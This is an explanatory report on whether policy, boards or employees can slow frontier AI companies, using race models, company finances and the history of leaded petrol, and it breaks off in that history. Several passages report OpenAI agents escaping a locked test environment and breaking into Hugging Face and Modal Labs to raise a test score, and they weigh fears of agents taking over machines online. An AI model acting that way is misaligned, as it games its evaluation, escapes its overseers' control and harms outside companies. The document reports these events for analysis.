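# Can policy, law or insiders slow AI companies against competition and shareholder interests?

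## The pressures on AI companies and the ways they might be overridden

Frontier AI companies train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet and makes Gemini. In 2026 the leaders of all three asked for limits on their own industry. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period on a Saturday in September. On 30 November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each asked for strict limits, within hours of each other, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

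None of the AI companies has stopped building more capable models. They usually say that a company that slows down alone will lose to the ones that don't, while investors who have paid for enormous amounts of computing expect a return. Can a government, a board or a group of employees override those pressures, and for how long?

### The companies and their money

Google DeepMind can draw on its parent's profits, but OpenAI and Anthropic have had to raise most of their money from outside. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 from Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen others, and reportedly another $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). It plans to list its shares in 2027. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion at an offer price that valued the company at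 $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) describes this as the largest initial public offering in history.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to spending far more than their annual revenue. According to a July report that Deutscher cites, OpenAI's commitments for chips and data centers exceed $665 billion, about thirteen times its net annualized revenue of $50 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about twelve times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The payments are spread over years, and revenue at both companies is growing fast. But the contracts make sense only if revenue keeps growing, which probably requires better models.

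Neither figure means that a short delay would ruin anybody. Mowshowitz notes that before the listing Anthropic still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive. Instead, a delay puts at risk the growth that investors have already paid for.

### Why some of their own people want a slower pace

People inside the companies worry mostly about alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks capabilities are now improving faster than alignment, and gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

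One pressure is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly for this reason. Anthropic had disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

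The other is the Hugging Face incident. In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over machines across the whole internet.

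Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Both statements appear in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 25%. These are personal judgements, not based on any agreed method.

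Anthropic also told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weaker evidence of alarm than it looks. Nolan thought the disclosures were perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public, but Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger.

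Some of the companies' appeals for regulation may also be insincere, since a company can support rules in general while fighting each specific one. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

### Two pressures: competition and shareholder interests

AI companies face competitive pressure because they could lose customers, researchers or influence to a rival. Customers respond to a weaker model within months, and the company's growth slows. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, but Mowshowitz considers that poor by the company's standards and attributes it partly to its models slipping in practical quality relative to its rivals'. OpenAI's growth was also slow in the first half of the year, and it picked up after the company launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

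AI companies' leads are also short. Amodei wrote, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A one-quarter delay could therefore change who is in front. Axios compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be safer if all slowed down, but each fears being the only one to do it.

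Competition can weaken or strengthen safety. In a race to the bottom, each company cuts safety because its rivals do. Amodei believes a race to the top can partly counteract this, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how it works in hiring. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, but the account comes from the person with most reason to believe it. Amodei also admits that the mechanism has a drawback, because the leading company has the strongest pull on the others and staying in the lead speeds up the field.

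Shareholders are a separate source of pressure because they expect growth and can sell their shares or refuse new money if they don't get it. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes a scenario in which OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot first, analysts decide that Anthropic is slow and too safe, and its managers face angry investors at the next quarterly call, even if holding back was the right decision.

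Directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully on behalf of the corporation and its shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This structure gives directors room to slow down, but Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock because of it.

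Competition and shareholder pressure call for different remedies, even though a company that falls behind its rivals usually disappoints its shareholders too. Allowing a board to ignore its shareholders does not remove the pressure from competitors. A nonprofit laboratory with no shareholders, for example, would still lose researchers to a faster rival. Investors would also still ask a monopolist for growth.

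### Who could override them

**Government policy and law.** A legislature can set rules for every company in its territory, and a regulator or a court can order a company to stop. Of the three overrides, only this one can bind rivals directly, which is why Amodei asks for legislation: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Companies that tried to agree on limits among themselves could break competition law, and Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination will need government support. But a national law applies only within that country, and companies may influence the rules or the regulator to suit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture.

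**A company's own governance.** A board can refuse to approve a training run or dismiss a chief executive. A company can also publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which risks require which safeguards. Anthropic has gone further than most by creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove a majority of its directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters through a special share. Mowshowitz reads the documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

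In an article about a Harvard Law paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, Fortune (2026) counted only three companies that had ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors in a for-profit business. One ended in failure, one had already broken down once, and the third was Anthropic, which had just filed to go public. Whatever its design, a board governs only one company, so the most it can do is order that company to slow down, without any assurance that rivals will do the same.

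Insiders, including current and former employees, safety teams and individual directors, can object internally, leak documents, organise or leave. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Others stay and petition. More than 1,200 employees signed a July statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow development. Insiders know more than any regulator, and the best researchers are hard to replace. But insiders who aren't directors have no authority to stop anything. Their objections have an effect only if a manager, a director, a lawmaker or the public acts on them, or if so many people leave that the work suffers.

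### Four questions for judging an override

An attempt to override the pressures can make headlines and change very little. Four questions help to tell how much it achieved, and with small changes they also fit older industries such as fuel and refrigerants:

1. What did it hold back: a release, a training run or the research itself?
2. For how long?
3. Did rivals follow?
4. Did anyone later reverse it?

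What rivals do matters because the pace of development is how fast the best models improve, whoever makes them. If one company waits while the others carry on, the main result may be that another company takes the lead.

What an override holds back is the easiest of the four to get wrong, because the public sees releases but rarely research. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March. With the model's help, its researchers need six months to build the successor, which is therefore due on 1 September. Without that help, they would work at half the speed.

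If a regulator forbids the company to sell the model until 1 June, customers wait three months, but the company's researchers still use it from the first day, so the successor still arrives on 1 September. It might arrive a little early, because chips that would have served customers can be used for experiments.

Suppose instead that the regulator allows the sale but bars the company from using the model in research until 1 June. Working at half speed, the researchers do six weeks' worth of work in three months, so the successor is delayed until the middle of October. Only a complete halt to research on the successor delays it by the full three months, to 1 December. All three orders last three months, so anyone comparing them only by length would rate them the same.

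Delaying a training run can delay dangerous capabilities by much less time. In November Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, on very large amounts of data, and other research continued. The forecasting group AI Futures Project modelled the effect, and *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The group thinks its model somewhat underestimates the delay, and any such model rests on guesses about how AI research speeds up, but the gap between six weeks and three days is large enough to take seriously.

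### What people disagree about

Some people think the pressures are too strong for any company to resist alone. The employees who signed the July statement cited "intense competitive pressure". Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would not slow down on its own, and that it had told investors it would lose to rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement. Governments may face financial pressure too. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI, which gives elected officials their own reason to avoid a slowdown.

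David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that AI companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. No law forbids them from slowing down, and Anthropic delayed training without any outside order a month after Mowshowitz's verdict. The companies reply that slowing themselves would not slow the rest of the field.

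That reply leads to the view that only binding rules for everyone will work. Amodei wants legislation that would let the government block dangerous training and releases. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Companies would prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Both are forms of coordinated slowdown, or pacing, in which several companies or countries accept a limit together. Supporters disagree about how wide the agreement must be. Amodei puts cooperation among democratic countries ahead of a deal with China, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects making the risk very small to take many years. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

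Others think slowing down would be a mistake even if it were possible, partly because it would delay AI's benefits. Amodei makes this argument too, although he wants a slower pace. He expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a delay would mean that more people die of diseases AI could have cured.

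The other reason is rival states. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause," arguing that China won't and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. Amodei shares enough of this worry to call a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland would instead pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

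## The argument that a racing company will not slow down alone

The companies' case against slowing down alone runs roughly like this:

1. Whoever has the best models gains customers, researchers and influence, and whoever falls behind loses them.
2. Taking more care takes time.
3. Leads are short, so a company that takes much more care than its rivals soon falls behind.
4. No company can count on its rivals to slow down when it does.
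5. If one company slows and the others don't, dangerous AI arrives almost as soon, perhaps from a less careful developer.

A company that slows down alone therefore bears most of the losses and prevents little of the harm. People use this argument both to predict what companies will do and to excuse them for doing it. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by AI company employees, applies it to countries as well.

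Whether the conclusion holds depends on quantities that the argument leaves vague, such as how much a company minds losing. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a way to put numbers on these quantities.

### Two versions of the dilemma

Suppose two equally strong companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. The numbers below are invented scores for how good each outcome is for each company, with A's first.

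| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if they slowed. Axios compared the AI companies' position to this game, the prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because a company that believed its rival's promise to slow down would still gain by breaking its own. A fine of 2 for racing would solve it, because slowing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did.

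The score of 4 for racing alone may be too high, since a company that wins by cutting corners can cause a disaster that ruins it too. Lower that score to 2 and leave the rest unchanged:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A now does better by slowing too, so neither company has a reason to break an agreement that it expects the other to keep. But if B races, A still does better by racing. It is therefore stable for both to slow or for both to race, and which happens depends on whether each trusts the other to slow. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so A does better by slowing if *p* is above one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt.

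Some of the companies' leaders have described their own position this way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and ask why such an agreement is hard.

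In the model, two companies keep developing a technology until each decides to stop for good. Every further step raises a company's profits and adds to the chance of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. Suppose another month of work would raise a company's future profits by 5% if its rival made no further progress. The company continues if that month carries a 3% chance of disaster. At 6% it would rather stop, as long as its rival stops too. If both companies are rational and each can see immediately when the other has stopped, neither goes past the point where the added risk outweighs the added profit. They still go at least as far as a monopolist would.

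The result is much worse when the companies doubt each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops, and neither notices immediately when the other has stopped. With little trust, the companies always race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to the end, and both outcomes are stable. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. Quicker detection isn't always an improvement, because at moderate trust it gives each company a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

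*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a later paper by the same economists, studies companies that can change speed and resume after a pause. In it, the danger grows as the best AI model gets further ahead of what safety research can handle. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, only holding back is stable when it is high, and either can happen in between. Faster safety research makes restraint easier but doesn't guarantee it. Restraint is harder when companies hide their newest models for a while before releasing them, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival can react.

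In both models the companies care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. So even two companies that trusted each other completely might accept more risk than the public would.

### How much care a leader can afford

Companies decide how many tests to run and how long to wait for the results, but they rarely choose between stopping and going at full speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models the decision about testing.

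Each team in the model has a certain capability and picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

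Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader's is higher by *D*. If the leader picks safety *s*, the follower can win only with a safety level below *s* − *D*. It has two options:

- It can undercut the leader by going just below *s* − *D*. It wins, its AI is safe with a probability of about *s* − *D*, and that is what this option is worth to it.
- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI is safe with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.

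The follower undercuts if *s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*). Rearranging gives *se* > *D*, or *s* > *D*/*e*. So the highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut is *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1.

If the leader is ahead by *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 1, its safety level can be only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and *e* = 0.4, its safety level can rise to 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. The leader can take more care in the second case because the follower minds losing less.

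If the leader takes complete precautions anyway and *e* = 0.4, the follower can win at a safety level just under 0.8. The chance of disaster falls to about 20%, and the leader gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, compared with the 0.5 it would have got by winning. Slowing down alone would therefore make the world much safer in this case and lower the leader's payoff only slightly. But the leader could then retake first place by reducing its precautions a little. The follower would reduce its own in reply, and so on until the leader was back at 0.5. To avoid this, the leader needs some way to commit itself to complete precautions.

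This encouraging result also depends on the follower fearing a disaster as much as the leader does. A follower that thinks the danger is imaginary would take few precautions even if it had time for more, so the companies would be right that slowing down alone achieves little.

### More rivals, more information and some luck

Adding competitors usually makes the race more dangerous. Adding information usually does too, because a team that learns its rival is close behind gains a reason to cut corners. Suppose capabilities range evenly from 0 to 1 and enmity is at its maximum. The formulas in the paper by Armstrong and colleagues then give two teams a 50% chance of disaster if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, and a 67% chance if both know everything. For five teams, the chances are 80% and 83%.

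An exception arises when each team knows only its own strength and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Extra teams then reduce the danger, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

Openness is dangerous in this model and mostly helpful in Fudenberg and Koh's because companies learn different things. Armstrong and colleagues consider a single race in which a team learns how strong its rival is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race continues, and a company that learns whether its rival has slowed down can respond. An outside inspector might give rivals only the useful information by confirming that a company had kept its promise without revealing how good its models were.

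In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, which is also unrealistic because research involves luck. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) give the weaker team some chance of winning. The more luck matters, the less a team gains by cutting corners, so the race is usually safer. Openness also becomes safer than secrecy, unless very small leads decide the race. Teams that discover they are far apart compete less, which outweighs the harm when teams discover they are close.

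One historical example is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated how many long-range missiles they had, and the United States, believing it was behind, hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. AI companies also have to guess what their rivals have built but not yet released, and could make a similar error.

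Emery-Xu and colleagues then drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If losers can cause one too, each side gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes less care. This version is probably closer to AI, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, without any company having won the race.

A penalty would solve the prisoner's dilemma above, but it would not improve every race. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulated a population of developers who copy whichever strategy pays best. Careless developers work faster than careful ones, but they risk a setback that wipes out their gains. If carelessness makes them 1.5 times as fast and the prize is near, there are three possibilities:

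| Chance of a setback | What developers do | Effect of regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | They choose safety without being forced | None |
| 33% to 78% | They cut corners, though all would gain if all were careful | Helpful |
| Below 33% | They cut corners, and on average they gain from it | Harmful |

The lower limit is a risk of one third. Below it, working 1.5 times as fast is worth it for the whole group, because 1.5 multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback is more than 1. The upper limit is much higher because a careless developer takes the entire prize from a careful one, so the risk must be greater before a developer has enough reason to be careful on its own.

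These figures shouldn't be taken as advice about AI. Han and colleagues found the same pattern when a setback also hurt other developers in the race, but their model doesn't include harm to anyone outside it. If an accident could kill bystanders, a 33% risk would be far too high to leave unregulated. The model is still useful for showing that competition creates a conflict between private and common interests only under some conditions. A regulator needs to know the risk and the gain in speed to tell whether those conditions apply.

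All of this is theory, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) lends it some support, at least on the behaviour of those who are losing.

### How large the leads are

Amodei estimates that leads are usually at most a few months between US companies and 6 to 12 months over China. Dan Wang similarly puts the lead over China at six to nine months in *America and China*, a November article for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, and Parrack (2026) puts it at a few months in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* Good figures for the gaps between US companies are harder to find, partly because companies don't release their strongest models right away.

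Using these numbers in the race model requires knowing how long full precautions would take. If they would delay a model by a year, a three-month lead gives *D* = 3/12, or 0.25. If they would delay it by five years, the same lead gives only 0.05. The table shows what share of the full precautions a leader could take in each case without losing its lead. Three months represents the gap between US companies, and nine months the gap between the United States and China.

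| Full precautions take | Lead | Affordable share if *e* = 1 | Affordable share if *e* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 months | 25% | 63% |
| 1 year | 9 months | 75% | 100% |
| 5 years | 3 months | 5% | 13% |
| 5 years | 9 months | 15% | 38% |

This is only an illustration, since the model treats AI as one race with one finish, but it helps explain why people who accept the same estimates of the lead recommend different things. Amodei hopes an extra year or two is enough, in which case the US lead covers much of the time needed. Lifland expects it to take many years, which would be far longer than any existing lead.

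The table also shows what US companies could gain by acting together. A company that slows alone can lose about three months before a domestic rival passes it. If all the US companies slowed at once, they could lose nine months before China passed them. Amodei similarly writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could pace AI by itself, points out that global agreement is necessary only if China would otherwise overtake the United States.

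If US companies slowed down, China might not catch up by the full length of the delay. Chinese developers learn partly by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that if American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less valuable secrets to steal. That would slow China as well, though nobody knows by how much.

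The United States also has far more compute (the chips and data centers that train and run AI). Wang estimates that it has about seven times as much as China, and Parrack about nine times. Parrack also estimates that a leading US company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. If so, the United States could give up some of its lead and win it back later. Anthropic, which wants to preserve the American advantage, calls compute the most important ingredient in frontier AI.

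Much of this depends on US export controls continuing to work, and it does little to reassure an American company considering slowing down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to spend roughly similar amounts on computing, so neither could expect to catch up easily after letting the other get ahead. The argument against slowing alone is therefore stronger for a company facing a domestic rival than for the United States facing China, although politicians mostly talk about China.

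### Is falling behind as costly as the companies think?

Taking care may slow a company less than it seems to. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months by the end of October 2026. A company that worked more steadily might avoid some of these setbacks and arrive at about the same time. This is plausible for precautions that catch faults early, but less so for a long halt while researchers work on a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

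The models also give reason to examine enmity closely. With a one-year delay and a three-month lead, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.4 raises the precautions the leader can take from 25% to 63%, about as much as lengthening the lead to seven and a half months would. Enmity depends partly on beliefs that may be wrong. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too.

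A follower that isn't very hostile may be in less of a hurry. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states competing for risky technologies, a state that trails a moderately hostile rival doesn't use the technology before it has caught up. This gives the leader more time than it would have against a bitter enemy.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* that people have held back many technologies that promised large benefits. Biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s while they worked out safety rules, and human cloning has never become an industry. These cases show that useful technologies aren't always built as fast as possible, but they are a weaker guide to what AI companies will do, because the biologists had no investors waiting for a return on hundreds of billions of dollars.

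*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, more directly challenges the idea that winning is worth the risk. It argues that a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would defeat its own purpose. If superintelligence would give one country decisive military power, its rivals have a strong reason to attack before that country builds it. The country may also fail to control an AI that powerful. The beliefs that make winning look so valuable also make the race look terrible, so Katzke and Futerman think the countries face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Their situation would resemble the second payoff table.

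*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that either pause completely or race at a 15% risk of catastrophe. Self-interest can lead both to pause, depending partly on how much better off the winner of a race would be than the loser. A country may accept the 15% risk if losing would mean permanent subordination.

A leader who doesn't believe in the danger will see the first payoff table, while Katzke and Futerman see the second. So warnings about AI can make an agreement easier if leaders on both sides believe them, even though the warnings don't change the technology.

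### The race to the top

The race to the top is meant to make good safety practices profitable, so that rivals want them too. Hiring is one route Amodei describes. Companies can also adopt safety techniques that others publish, and published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. He distinguishes the race to the top from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds an unsafe one.

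The first payoff table shows how large such rewards would have to be. Suppose a reputation for care brings a company recruits and customers worth an extra *b* whenever it slows down. Slowing then gives it 3 + *b* if its rival slows and *b* if its rival races, while racing gives it 4 and 1. If *b* is greater than 1, slowing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the dilemma disappears. If *b* is less than 1, the company loses less by slowing than it would without the reward, but racing is still the better choice.

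Amodei's main evidence, the messages from Anthropic's recruits to the companies they turned down, suggests that *b* is above zero for practices that recruits notice. But he reports only that those companies became more interested in a practice, not that they adopted it, and he does not name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but says it could mislead Anthropic's rivals. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever they think the company wants praised, so its rivals may overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits.

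A company can also get competitors to copy some practices more easily than others. Publishing a risk report or letting in outside evaluators takes little time, so a modest reward could be enough to persuade them. Slowing down is much harder to spread this way because the leading company has the most influence on the others, as Amodei admits, and a company that slows down a lot won't lead for long.

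Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and drawing its rivals into both. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for what it is trying to build. On that view, the company speeds up the dangerous race in return for safety gains that won't be enough. He adds that a company in second place, or sharing first, could also set an example. Amodei agrees but thinks the effect would be weaker.

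The hiring story can't settle this, because it doesn't show how fast the other companies would have gone if Anthropic had never existed. The race to the top may well have made the industry more careful at a given speed, but there is much less reason to think it has slowed the industry down.

### The race as an excuse

If competition really keeps a company from slowing down alone, it makes sense for that company to ask the government to restrain everyone. Sacks finds this too convenient, and the AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, saw merit in the same objection when critics raised it against the employees' statement. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as a year earlier, despite Amodei's appeals.

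That finding is embarrassing for Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the appeals are insincere. A company trapped in a prisoner's dilemma would speed up when its rivals did, even if it wished everyone would stop, and so would a company that merely used its rivals as an excuse. Telling them apart requires looking at choices the two would make differently.

One test of whether a company races only because its rivals do is whether it supports a specific law that would bind them all. Such a law would remove the company's stated reason for racing, so it should welcome the law if it is sincere. Finding faults in every draft would suggest that it isn't, though the test isn't perfect, because some drafts are bad and a sincere company could object to them too.

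The argument is weaker when a company is ahead. In the race model, a leader with any lead at all can always take some extra care. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next large training run suggests that at least one company had some time to spare. Competition may explain why a company won't slow down by two years, but it doesn't explain well why one would refuse to slow down by a few weeks when its nearest rival is months behind.

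## Leaded petrol and CFCs: a regulation that took decades and one that worked

An industry can delay or weaken a law that would bind all its companies, or shape it to suit itself. How far it succeeds varies a lot, even when the same company is involved. The chemical company DuPont had large stakes in both tetraethyl lead, which refiners added to petrol to make engines run better, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging gases used in refrigerators and spray cans.

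Leaded petrol caused a public scandal in the United States in 1924, but the government didn't order refiners to cut the lead for health reasons until 1973. An international treaty on CFCs came only 13 years after the first scientific warning, and CFC production has since almost ended.

### Why regulation often fails

Regulation often pits a few companies with a lot to lose against a large public whose members each have little to gain. The economist Mancur Olson argued that the small group usually organises better, because each member gains enough from winning to justify the effort. George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, cited US limits on imported oil, which around 1970 cost the country at least $5 billion a year. That was about $25 per American, too little for most people to fight over, while a few oil companies shared very large gains.

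As ProMarket (2021) explains, Stigler concluded from Olson's argument that producers usually win. He claimed that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for its benefit, and this became the classic statement of regulatory capture. Established companies especially want rules that keep newcomers out, and Stigler noted that the board regulating US airlines hadn't allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry only 7,000 pounds if they competed with the railways by serving two or more stations, but 14,000 pounds if they served just one railway station.

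A company can also influence a regulator through the evidence, because it knows its product best and may pay for most of the research on it. The prospect of a job in the industry can influence regulators too. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) mentions a US telecommunications commissioner who became a vice-president at a regulated company little more than a year after a series of decisions that suited the industry. Officials who spend a lot of time with an industry's managers may also come to think like them. Aviation regulators have even let manufacturers' employees certify parts of their employers' aircraft.

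Carpenter and Moss think people are too quick to blame capture, though. Stigler inferred the purpose of a rule from its effects, but nearly every rule benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Before calling a regulation captured, Carpenter and Moss want to see three things:

- a definition of the public interest that others could dispute;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
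- evidence that the industry deliberately did enough to cause a good part of the shift.

The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* objects that hardly any case could meet the stricter standard, because people disagree about what the public interest is. The standard still matters for choosing a remedy. Stigler's followers often recommended deregulation, which doesn't help if the industry's aim was to weaken the rules. Carpenter and Moss also think that many partly captured regulators do more good than harm, so repairing them makes more sense than abolishing them.

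### Leaded petrol

In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that a little lead stopped engine knock, in which fuel burns at the wrong moment and wastes power. Thomas Midgley, who led the work, calculated that leaded petrol could take a fifth of the market and earn about $36 million a year (Kovarik 2005, *Ethyl*). General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey sold the additive through a joint company, the Ethyl Corporation. DuPont, which owned part of General Motors, made the additive.

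In October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. In *A 'Gift of God'?*, Rosner and Markowitz count at least six other deaths at DuPont and General Motors plants since September 1923. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded petrol.

The companies had already arranged for the US Bureau of Mines to test whether the exhaust fumes were dangerous. General Motors paid for the study, and the bureau agreed not to tell newspapers about its progress. By June 1924 the company also wanted to see manuscripts before publication, and the bureau agreed. Two months later Ethyl asked for and got the right to approve them. The day after the last of the five workers died, the bureau announced that the danger to the public seemed remote. Alice Hamilton, an expert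 on industrial poisons at Harvard, pointed out that the experimenters had kept the animals' cages well ventilated.

This episode comes closer than most to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test, because the contracts are direct evidence of what the companies wanted and how they got it. But the contracts don't prove that the bureau would have reached a different conclusion without them.

The Surgeon General, head of the US Public Health Service, called a conference on leaded petrol in May 1925. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, described the additive as an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Their main disagreement was over whether the additive had to be proven safe before it could be sold, as Henderson wanted,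 or proven harmful before it could be banned, as the companies wanted.

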